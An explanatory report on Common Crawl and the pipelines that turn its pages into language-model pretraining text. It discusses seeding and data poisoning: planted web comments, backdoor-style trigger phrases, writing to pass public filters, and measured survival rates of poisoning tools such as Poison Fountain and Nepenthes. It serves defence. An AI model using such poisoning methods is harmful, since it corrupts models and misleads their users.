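# Common Crawl as a Shared Source of AI Training Text and the Case for Pooled Defenses Against Seeding

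## What is Common Crawl, and how does a web page become training text?

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit that copies part of the public web about once a month and gives the copies away. The name also refers to the archive, which holds more than ten petabytes. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it as raw material for a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a model first learns to predict the next word. Because many developers start from this archive and clean it in similar ways, someone who plants text on the web to influence future models can reach several of them at once. The overlap also means that developers could share the work of finding planted text. Both possibilities depend on how a page gets from the web into a corpus.

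### A small part of the web

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google. He had come to worry that Google's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation." *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which draws on interviews with the organization's director and its main crawl engineer, reports that Elbaz wanted to give researchers and small companies free web data on a search engine's scale. AI training was not the purpose, and for most of the archive's history its main users were researchers from various fields. After OpenAI reported in 2020 that most of the training text for GPT-3 came from filtered Common Crawl data, many model builders began using the archive. Common Crawl had one employee at around that time and now has about 18.

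In October 2026 the crawler collected 2.16 billion pages in two weeks from 34.3 million registered domains (names such as example.org, including everything under them), according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 830 million of the addresses were ones no earlier crawl had visited.

That is still a small part of the web. The exact share is unknown because nobody knows how many pages exist, but the crawl engineer told Baack that the archive's share was "very, very small." The organization's internal list of known addresses held 25 billion entries in August 2023, more than eleven times the number of pages in the October 2026 crawl.

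Some of these gaps are deliberate. The director thought a crawl ten times larger would reach into lower-ranked pages and bring back more junk. The crawler also takes only a sample of each site, so the archive holds some Wikipedia articles but never all of them. Other gaps come from site owners, who can block the crawler with a few lines in robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should leave alone. Common Crawl obeys it, and Facebook and the New York Times both block most or all of their pages. Some owners block the crawler without knowing it. Burns (2026) warns in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* that the default settings of content delivery networks and web firewalls now silently block AI crawlers. Burns also puts the English share of a mid-2026 crawl at roughly 41 percent, far above what a fair sample of the world's languages would give.

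### How the crawler chooses pages

Since 2017 the crawler, CCBot, has depended mainly on links. Common Crawl computes a score for each domain called harmonic centrality, which measures how near the rest of the web is to it. For a domain *x* the score is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over every other domain y,

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A domain that links straight to *x* adds 1, a domain two steps away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to *x* adds nothing. PageRank, the measure that Google made famous, gives more weight to links from important sites. Harmonic centrality treats all linking sites alike and looks only at distance. Common Crawl uses both, but the crawl engineer considered harmonic centrality the better of the available measures at avoiding spam.

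CCBot is more likely to visit a domain with a high score, and it takes more pages from it. Each page inherits its domain's score, and the scheduling software then raises the priority of new addresses and those it has not fetched for a while. The cutoff score changes with the monthly quota. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, wrote on its blog in July 2026 that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, which frees capacity for new and changing ones.

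*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) compared 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 and fitted a model in which some domains appear in every crawl while the rest come and go. The best fit put about 40 percent of domains in the permanent group. The researchers, all Common Crawl staff, report that this simplified model does not fully fit the remaining domains. The model also describes domains rather than pages, so any given crawl may still miss a page on a permanent domain. Even so, a page on a well-linked site is much more likely to be collected than the same page on a new site that nobody links to, and if CCBot never fetches a page, later filters cannot add it.

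Common Crawl selects pages with almost no regard for what they say. The director told Baack that hate speech, for instance, stays in the archive because some researchers want to measure it, and that sorting content is a job for whoever uses the data. The one exception is spam. Networks of junk pages that link to one another can trap a crawler, and staff intervene manually to free it. Otherwise, nobody examines a page's content until a developer downloads it.

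### From a captured page to a corpus

Suppose a motoring blog publishes an 800-word review of a small family car, with a menu at the top and a dozen reader comments underneath. Other sites link to the blog, and CCBot visits.

The crawler downloads the page's HTML, the code that contains its text and layout, and cuts off anything beyond 5 mebibytes. Common Crawl then publishes three kinds of file. WARC files hold the full response from the server, WAT files hold metadata such as headers and links, and WET files hold plain text. The WARC files never change once written, so if the blogger later corrects the review or deletes a comment, the captured copy keeps the old version.

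The developer carries out all the steps after this, in a sequence called a curation pipeline. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents one such pipeline in detail. The team works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The first step is to extract the text from the page. Common Crawl provides extracted text in its WET files, but Penedo and colleagues found that these kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. They instead ran an open-source tool called trafilatura on the WARC files, and small models trained on the resulting text did clearly better than those trained on the WET files. For the car review, this step removes the menu but may keep the comments, depending on the tool and how the blog builds its pages.

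Next the pipeline checks the page's address against a blocklist, a list of sites, addresses or words that cause a page to be dropped. FineWeb's blocklist targets adult content, so a motoring blog passes. A language detector then estimates how likely the text is to be English, and FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the work to other languages, reports that about 40 percent of documents meet this threshold.

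The rules that follow are crude and quick. They check the number of words in the document, repeated lines, and the proportion of characters that are letters. Several come from C4, a corpus that Google made from a single Common Crawl snapshot in 2019. C4's rules dropped any document containing a curly bracket, on the assumption that it was probably computer code. Small changes in the thresholds these rules use have large effects. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan with looser rules, because the usual ones threw away mathematics and technical writing. The looser rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the conventional thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion.

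A quality classifier is a small model that scores each document so that the developer can drop the low scorers. The people who train it decide what counts as quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize educational text and used it to cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The car review would enter FineWeb but probably not FineWeb-Edu. The classifier in Li and colleagues' pipeline scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and the pipeline drops any document that does badly on one of the four. When they examined the rejected documents, they found that these had mostly failed because of garbled text, broken sentences or other format problems, rather than factual errors. A fluent but false document would probably pass a filter like that. Some developers do try to score substance. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model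 trained partly on Common Crawl data up to October 2025, lists factual accuracy among the qualities that its pipeline rates.

The last major step is the removal of duplicates. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far too long, so most pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. In FineWeb's version, software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, turns every run into a number with a hash function, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals *s*, the share of their distinct runs that they have in common. Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group agreed. The probability of a match is then

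1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which comes to about 77 percent for documents that share three-quarters of their runs and about 5 percent for documents that share half.

FineWeb removes duplicates within each of its 96 snapshots but not across them, because removing them across snapshots barely improved the resulting models. So if CCBot captures the car review in three months, FineWeb can contain it three times.

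Li and colleagues published document counts for each stage of their pipeline, which covers English pages from twelve years of crawls.

| Stage | Documents left (billions) | Share of previous stage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 184.9 | |
| Exact copies removed | 41.4 | 22% |
| Blocklist applied | 39.1 | 94% |
| Rules applied | 34.2 | 87% |
| Quality classifier applied | 23.2 | 68% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 6.4 | 28% |

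About nine-tenths of the documents removed were copies or near-copies of others. The blocklist, the rules and the classifier together removed some 18 billion out of 178 billion. These proportions would differ in a stricter pipeline, and Meituan's team later sampled its final two trillion tokens from the 6.4 billion remaining documents, favoring informative text. The order of steps also varies between developers (this team removed exact copies near the start), but the basic design varies less. *FLUX* (2026), which proposes its own pipeline, describes existing ones for Common Crawl as largely homogeneous at the core.

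### Seeding and poisoned documents

Now suppose that one of the dozen comments under the car review says that Citroëns are more reliable than Renaults, and that its author has posted similar remarks under thousands of other articles in the hope that future chatbots will recommend Citroëns. This is an example of seeding, which means placing text on the web to change the claims or behavior that future models learn. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) used this same pair of car makers in its experiments.

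Most of the filters described above judge whole documents, so if the extraction tool keeps the comment, they keep or discard it along with the review above it. Removing duplicates does not help much either, because even if the comments are identical, the thousands of articles they sit under are all different.

Researchers call a document poisoned when somebody has planted it, or planted text in it, to change a model trained on it. The word implies a harmful aim. Graf and colleagues consider aims well beyond car sales. An attacker might want a model to repeat a political narrative, to comply with dangerous requests, or to produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears, so that users can't get help on that subject.

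Readers often can't tell the aim from the text. A sincere Citroën owner could have written the same comment, word for word. Many people also try openly to get their pages into training data, and Common Crawl helps them. The guide that Burns announced sets out five checks for site owners who want AI systems to know about them, which take about 90 minutes with free tools. A company that follows the guide and describes its products honestly is trying to shape what models say, but few people would call that poisoning. A filter that removed all text written with models in mind would remove a good deal of ordinary marketing. A pattern across many pages is more likely to reveal a campaign than any single page.

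Seeding also differs from an attack on a developer's own systems. An intruder who breaks into a company's servers to edit its corpus needs access that the company can restrict, and may leave traces in the company's logs. The attacker Graf and colleagues have in mind is an ordinary web user, with no access to the developer's code, data or model and no control over which pages the crawler visits. This person can comment on other people's sites, as in the car example. Earlier researchers studied two other routes, editing Wikipedia and buying web addresses that published datasets still point to. Posting thousands of automated comments may well break the host sites' rules, but it does not breach the developer's systems. The developer itself downloads the text months later, in an archive that gives the web address but usually doesn't record who wrote which words.

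The seeder has one more advantage. Many of the filters are public, so anyone can run a draft through them before posting it.

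## How much of different developers' training text comes from Common Crawl?

*There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) puts Common Crawl's share of the training text for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, at about 60 percent, while *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) puts it at more than 80 percent. Both are right, because one figure describes the text used in training and the other describes the text collected. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 410 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens OpenAI had collected, or 82 percent. During training, OpenAI drew more heavily on Wikipedia, books and other text that it considered better, which reduced Common Crawl's share of the mix to 60 percent. Most figures for newer corpora give Common Crawl's share of the text collected, which can differ a good deal from its share of the text used in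 training.

Baack also reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them, or 64 percent, used a filtered version of Common Crawl in pretraining. The list came mainly from two survey papers and left out image generators and adapted versions of existing models. The number may be higher, because some developers, including OpenAI with GPT-4 and Meta with Llama 2, published nothing about their training data.

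Most developers reused a version of the archive that somebody else had filtered, often Google's C4 or Pile-CC, from the research group EleutherAI. Meta's first Llama model used two versions because its developers thought that variety improved performance. BigScience, an international project begun in 2021 to build an open model, included Common Crawl text partly because leaving it out might have spoiled comparisons with earlier models.

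### Corpora that anyone can inspect

Developers who publish their training text still rely heavily on Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues give its share of three large recent corpora, and C4 is worth considering alongside them because so many models have used it.

| Corpus | Builder | Year | Share from Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google | 2019 | All (one snapshot) |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | 2024 | All |
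| DCLM | A group of universities and companies | 2024 | All |
| Dolma 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 2025 | 97% of documents |

The Dolma 3 figure counts the documents available to the developers. A scientific paper counts the same as a short web page, so the archive's share of the tokens is probably lower.

The newest methods also start from Common Crawl. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (December 2026) replaces the usual extraction tools and filters with a language model that follows a written description of useful training text. Running a large model over billions of pages would cost too much, so the researchers trained a chain of small, fast models to imitate it. The chain matched the large model's decisions about what to keep 94.6 percent of the time. The researchers used the chain to build Atlantic-CC, a Common Crawl corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens.

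Many developers now get Common Crawl text at second or third hand. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, released in November, whose public web text came from later versions of Nemotron-CC, a dataset that NVIDIA makes from Common Crawl. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, the first version held 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a language model had written 1.9 trillion. The K2-Horizon team discarded everything below medium-high quality. About three-quarters of what remained was synthetic, meaning that a model had rephrased web documents, translated them into English or turned them into questions and answers. Much of that wording never appeared on any website, but its content still comes from web pages.

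*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, combined 152 open datasets. Most of the text comes from a few producers, chiefly the Allen Institute, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European project called HPLT. Held traces these producers' datasets back to Common Crawl and two other public archives, the Internet Archive and the Software Heritage Archive, but doesn't give a share for each. The number of datasets a developer uses is therefore a poor guide to how many independent sources it has.

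Some large collections come from outside the archive. Common Corpus contains about two trillion tokens of out-of-copyright or openly licensed text, and two small models trained on it did about as well as others of their size. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) makes available 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, or 242 billion tokens. Marin takes scientific papers from the Common Pile, EleutherAI's collection of openly licensed text. But Held puts the training text of recent open-weight models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The Harvard books would supply less than 2 percent of the lower figure, and Common Corpus about 13 percent. A developer could train on such collections several times over, but they contain little of the recent, everyday writing found on the web.

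### Developers that keep their training text private

The closed companies have made a few older disclosures, including OpenAI's for GPT-3. The News/Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) also cites Google's paper on LaMDA, the model behind Google's early chatbot Bard, which lists C4 as a source. The training sources of later models are harder to determine. NVIDIA said it published Nemotron-CC partly because outsiders knew little about the exact makeup of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama models.

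Much of the argument that these companies no longer rely on Common Crawl is based on their having their own crawlers. Baack wrote in 2024 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI had their own crawlers, and that almost everyone else who disclosed their sources appeared to use Common Crawl. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a standards body for the news industry, also lists crawlers from Anthropic, Amazon, ByteDance, Huawei and DeepSeek. Hall writes that the big companies have "seemingly moved on" to custom crawlers.

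That is a reasonable inference, but a crawler shows only that a company collects pages. Some crawlers on IPTC's list fetch pages for a search product or to answer a user's question. A company that crawls for training may still want Common Crawl's older snapshots, because a crawler launched in 2023 cannot collect a page that went offline in 2018. None of this is enough to calculate what percentage of any closed model's training text comes from Common Crawl.

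Donations are even weaker evidence, because a company may help fund an archive without using much of it. The Alliance, which represents news and magazine publishers, calculated from Common Crawl's tax filings that over 60 percent of the money donated in 2024 came from donors tied to leading AI companies or data brokers. It names Anthropic and OpenAI among the three largest of these donors. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replies that donations from AI companies and other organizations cover a small fraction of its needs.

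The EU's AI Act could fill part of the gap. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for that summary has fields for the main public datasets and the crawlers they used. The template has no field for each dataset's exact share, so a company can comply without disclosing how much of its training text comes from Common Crawl.

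The difference between the two groups may matter less to a seeder than it appears. A company's own crawler visits many of the same public pages as CCBot, so planted text can reach a developer that has never downloaded anything from Common Crawl.

### Different pages from the same crawl

Two developers who start from the same snapshot can still end up with very different text. *Generative Curation* tested its method and two older ones, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, on the same pool of Common Crawl data. Its method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC. Even if the larger set included everything DCLM kept, that text would make up only about 7 percent of the set.

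The differences begin when text is extracted from the crawled pages, before any filter runs. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) used three different tools to extract text from the pages behind DCLM, then filtered and deduplicated each version in the same way, and different pages survived. The filters run on the extracted text, so a tool that leaves in a long menu or cuts a paragraph can change whether a page is kept.

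*FinGPT* (2023) compared two finished Finnish datasets, both made from Common Crawl but with different snapshots, extraction tools and filters. The larger dataset contained 65 percent of the smaller one's web addresses, while the smaller contained 29 percent of the larger one's. In a sample of 100,000 addresses that appeared in both, on average 73 percent of the five-word sequences in one dataset's version of a page also occurred in the other's, and 84 percent in the opposite direction. So a planted comment could be present in one developer's copy of a page and missing from another's.

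Small differences of this kind also make overlap hard to measure. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked for exact matches between whole documents and found that documents from C4 made up only 0.04 percent of mC4-en, a corpus about ten times larger that Google had built from a superset of the same crawls. The researchers suspected that formatting caused the low figure. Exact matching works well when one corpus copies another. For example, the same study found that half the unique documents in RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, came from C4.

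In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) avoided the formatting problem by looking for near-duplicates. They pooled the main public web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, applied their own quality rules, then kept one copy of each document. Their counts show how much of the remaining text had appeared in more than one corpus.

| Language | Tokens pooled (billions) | Tokens after removing duplicates (billions) | Share of those found in two or more corpora |
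|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 300.9 | 177.8 | 30% |
| Turkish | 307.2 | 167.6 | 33% |
| Hindi | 130.3 | 76.2 | 36% |

Around two-thirds of the distinct text in each language was therefore in only one corpus. Some of that reflects different crawl dates, and a few of the sources are unusual, such as a collection of PDFs. Alrashed and Orabona treat the overlap as agreement between independent teams, but the CulturaX corpus was partly assembled from the multilingual version of C4, so it is unsurprising that it shares more than nine billion Arabic tokens with C4.

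Specialized filtering can produce a much more distinctive corpus. Removing duplicates left about 94 percent of the documents in ArabicWeb24, an Arabic-only corpus, compared with 56 percent of the Arabic documents in FineWeb2. Alrashed and Orabona attribute the difference to ArabicWeb24's pipeline, which keeps good pages that other pipelines drop. The exact percentages call for some caution because the procedure keeps whichever copy comes first in a fixed order, so a corpus early in that order would lose fewer documents.

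The two researchers also propose using agreement between corpora as a filter. A model trained on Arabic text that at least two corpora had kept scored 0.161 on their tests, slightly better than the 0.154 from ArabicWeb24, the best single corpus. This is a sensible way to find well-formed text, but it offers less protection against a seeder who writes for the filters, because a document polished to pass one pipeline is more likely to pass the others.

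Marin found less duplication in a much larger pool. Removing duplicates across all 152 datasets cut 2.33 billion of 18.71 billion documents, or 12 percent, but only 8 percent of the tokens. Synthetic text may help explain this, because software that compares wording will usually fail to match a page with a model's rephrasing of it, even though both make the same claims.

These differences help determine which developers receive a single planted page. They matter much less when somebody plants text on thousands of pages, because each corpus will probably contain some of those pages, though not the same ones.

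### Will the dependence last?

IPTC checked the robots.txt files of about 500 publishers and found that 41.3 percent block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, from their entire sites, more than block any of the other 62 crawlers and automated tools it tracks. The share across the whole web is probably far lower. A developer wouldn't gain much by switching to its own crawler, since 38.1 percent of the publishers block OpenAI's GPTBot and 37.5 percent block Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Only 1.2 percent block Microsoft's Bing crawler, presumably because publishers want to appear in search results.

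A block in robots.txt applies only to future visits, and publishers now also want the pages already collected to be deleted. In a letter on April 29, 2026, the News/Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' content on request, forbid AI use of the archive in its terms, and post a warning to that effect on its opt-out registry. According to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out through the letter. Their list includes hundreds of domains.

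In June, a second trade group, Digital Content Next, went further and sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting, keeping and sharing protected content from the group's members, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). Its members include the Associated Press, the New York Times and NPR, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. The group argued that copyright does not depend on opting out. It also accused Common Crawl of telling some publishers that it was complying with their requests, then saying after long delays that technical costs had prevented it from doing so.

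Skrenta declined to comment specifically on the June letter. He told a Common Crawl forum that week that the organization was helping to develop open standards for site owners' preferences. None of the posts listed on Common Crawl's blog through November has a title that presents it as a reply to either letter. Common Crawl gave its fullest defense in November 2025, after The Atlantic accused it of misleading publishers. Skrenta wrote that CCBot does not go behind paywalls. He also wrote that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files, so it leaves affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools.

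PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* quotes a December 2024 letter in which Common Crawl's attorney told a publisher that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed," and reports that other publishers received figures of 70 and then 80 percent. If the files cannot change, it is unclear what those percentages measured.

The demands would have very different effects on AI developers. If publishers only block CCBot's future crawls, developers can still use more than a decade of older captures and every corpus already made from them. A ban on AI use would cover the whole archive and might stop law-abiding developers from downloading new snapshots, but other people already have copies of FineWeb and similar corpora.

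Despite blocking, Common Crawl's monthly archives from January to October 2026 still held between 1.97 and 2.3 billion pages each. But it is hard to tell from these totals which sites are missing, because the cutoff score moves with the monthly quota. When a well-linked newspaper blocks the crawler, the lower-ranked pages that the director was wary of can take its place. If many reputable sites do the same, the average quality of new snapshots should fall, though this is an inference from how the crawler works and nobody seems to have measured it.

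The loss of news articles would matter most for recent subjects. Old snapshots still hold years of newspaper articles about Citroën and Renault, but they contain nothing about a company founded next year. A seeder's pages about that company would compete with less professional reporting. Developers that can afford licenses may get the missing articles directly from publishers, but open projects that rely on free text would have fewer ways to replace them.

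## Which filters and blocklists do developers share, and what do they catch?

Developers who start from Common Crawl also borrow one another's cleaning tools. A few of these tools, or close copies of them, appear in most published pipelines.

| Tool | Who maintains it | What it was made for | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT1 site blocklist | Fabrice Prigent, Université Toulouse Capitole | Controlling web access in schools | Two or three times a week |
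| C4 word list | Nobody now; Shutterstock wrote it | Keeping offensive words out of search suggestions | Last version July 2020 |
| Gopher rules | Nobody; DeepMind published them in 2021 | Removing badly formed web text | None |
| DCLM classifier | The DCLM team | Finding text that resembles good answers and explanations | One release, 2024 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Hugging Face | Finding educational pages | One release, 2024 |

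The people who built these filters and blocklists were not trying to find seeding. Some of the tools remove a little of it by accident, along with a lot of legitimate text.

### The school blocklist

The UT1 blocklist takes its name from Université Toulouse 1, the older name of Université Toulouse Capitole. People and software both add sites to the list, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a version of the OSCAR corpus. A public copy, the university's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), held about 5.5 million entries in 65 categories in late 2024, and 85 percent of the entries were adult sites.

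OSCAR uses only the adult category of the UT1 blocklist. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of about 4.6 million addresses, originally meant for universities, with categories that match UT1's. FineWeb copied this step from RefinedWeb, and *FineWeb2* copied it from FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes an IBM corpus that starts from finished FineWeb text, so it inherits the blocklist's filtering without running it. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) and *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which covers an open multilingual model, also report using UT1.

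The list matched only 0.73 percent of the 832 million pages on which RefinedWeb's builders tried it, and some of those matches were mistakes. Among the domains with more than 4,000 matches each, the builders found harmless blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. There were fewer than 100 such domains, but they accounted for a significant part of everything the list removed.

Most developers use only a few of UT1's categories. *FLUX* describes a pipeline that rejects any domain in any category, and even this removed only 0.26 percent of the tokens. Taken literally, the rule is strange, because UT1 also has categories for newspapers, cooking sites, sites suitable for young children, and sex education sites that other filters mistake for pornography. Schools need such categories to decide what to allow.

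One category, "fakenews," comes close to a list of seeders. It has 1,085 entries, about 0.02 percent of the total, and OSCAR doesn't use it because it takes only the adult list. The category also lists whole sites, and no such list would include the respectable motoring blog where the Citroën comment from the earlier example appears.

### The C4 word list

The stock-image company Shutterstock used its *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to filter autocomplete results and recommendations. Staff chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?"

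Google's C4 team dropped every page that contained even one word from Shutterstock's list of obscene and otherwise bad words. A listing by Socket, a software security company, dates the list's latest version to July 2020. A successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, describes the original as no longer maintained and combines it with other lists to reach more than 50,000 words in 75 languages.

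*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8 percent) but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The researchers then sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, holding 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample the team read by hand, 22 percent of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" contained nothing offensive or sexual.

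The list also removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. A model based on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so some will be wrong, but random errors would be more likely to shrink this gap than to create it.

Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using such lists on web text, and several have. The C4 rules that Penedo and colleagues name as part of FineWeb do not include the word list. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier Allen Institute corpus, reports keeping only one C4 rule, on formatting. Lucie's builders did use the word list, through labels that came with the RedPajama corpus. Anyone who trains on C4 itself also inherits its gaps.

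The list offers almost no protection against seeding, because a seeder can promote a car, a politician or a false medical claim without using any of the words on it.

### The Gopher rules

DeepMind wrote filtering rules for MassiveText, the corpus behind its language model Gopher. They set limits on a document's length, average word length, symbols and repetition. *AboutMe* (2024), which examines whose web pages such filters remove, gives the cutoffs for repetition. For example, a page fails if duplicates make up more than 30 percent of its lines or its most common two-word phrase accounts for more than 20 percent of its characters.

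Nobody maintains the rules, so developers either rewrite them from the paper or copy someone else's code, and the versions come to differ. For example, Dolma's code checked the median word length instead of the mean used in the original paper.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) calls the Gopher rules standard across modern pipelines. FineWeb uses them with the original thresholds, Dolma uses all of them, and Lucie and RefinedWeb use them or rules modeled on them. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the filters behind the Allen Institute's newest corpus closely follow DCLM's. It also reports that limits on length removed about 40 percent of the documents in the starting pool, and limits on symbols another 22 percent. These simple rules about form removed far more documents than the blocklist filter for web addresses, which removed 0.9 percent.

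These filters also remove a lot of useful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that applying the original thresholds to technical web pages the company had already chosen for training would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in mathematics, code and science, or roughly 1.8 trillion tokens. Reflection now sorts pages by subject first and uses different filters for each. Meituan, whose looser rules were mentioned earlier, had the same complaint, and NVIDIA drops the traditional rules for text that its classifiers have already selected. At least among developers with the money to replace the standard filters, some are relying less on them.

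### Public quality classifiers

The DCLM classifier selects text that resembles sample answers for training chatbots or explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. For the FineWeb-Edu classifier, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores. They prompted Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor research abstracts. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3.

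Quality classifiers often disagree because each reflects its makers' idea of quality. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) ran ten of them on three million Common Crawl documents. NVIDIA's quality scores agreed fairly well with the filter behind GneissWeb, with a rank correlation of about 0.53 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), compared with −0.06 for DCLM's scores. The DCLM classifier also scored non-English sites much higher than English ones, perhaps because its makers intended it only for English.

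Reflection tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on pages that its staff had labeled good or bad. Each score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. DCLM scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu 0.52. The staff had deliberately picked difficult cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. On an ordinary sample of web pages, DCLM scored 0.60 and FineWeb-Edu 0.66, but a model that Reflection had set up labeled those pages, so the test partly measured agreement with Reflection's own preferences.

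Ostendorff points out that these classifiers all look only at the text of a page and ignore links and everything else about the site. This matters for seeding because researchers showed as early as 2007 that patterns of links identify web spam better than content alone, and a classifier that reads one page at a time cannot detect those patterns.

### A test with deliberately false text

Some opponents of AI now deliberately feed junk text to crawlers, so researchers can test filters on text that was actually planted. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, followed this activity from Reddit to finished training data. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI. In communities devoted to the dispute over AI, only 4.6 percent of the actions involved poisoning data, and altering images to confuse models was more common.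 Users said in 11 discussion threads that planted text would get through developers' filters, and in 16 that the filters would remove it.

The researchers examined the output of three tools. Site owners can redirect crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that generates new text and code with deliberate errors for each request. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of linked pages. Nepenthes fills the pages with sentences that sound plausible for a few words at a time but mean nothing, while Iocaine produces strings of words, titles and links.

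Three team members checked 158 Poison Fountain texts and found at least one error in 69.6 percent of them. For instance, a fluent report on a baseball game mentioned the "Fort Worth Astros," a team that does not exist.

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, all run by the tools' own developers. The Nepenthes maze supplied 495 of them, a blogger's homemade tarpit 55, and Poison Fountain 14. The researchers found nothing from five other addresses, including the one independent Poison Fountain site on their list. They also found 4,353 documents on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but left them out of the total because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed those sites. The crawler picks up this material, but there is little sign so far that it is spreading through ordinary websites, and a few thousand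 documents are very few compared with some two billion pages a month.

At least one page from the Nepenthes maze reached the released version of FineWeb. That version includes crawls up to June 2025, by which time Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from the maze. Zhang and colleagues searched the FineWeb text from two of the crawls, which had captured 36 of those pages, and found one among more than 443 million documents. It described the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch," and FineWeb's language detector identified it as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

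Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines from published components and ran several kinds of text through each. The table shows the share of each kind that passed the filters.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
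| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Finished FineWeb text | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The first row makes Poison Fountain text appear to survive FineWeb and C4 more often than ordinary pages because only 28 percent of the ordinary pages were in English, and these pipelines discard other languages. Among ordinary pages that passed the language check, 33.2 percent survived FineWeb and 46.8 percent survived C4. Compared with those pages, Poison Fountain text survived C4 at a similar rate and FineWeb at a noticeably lower rate.

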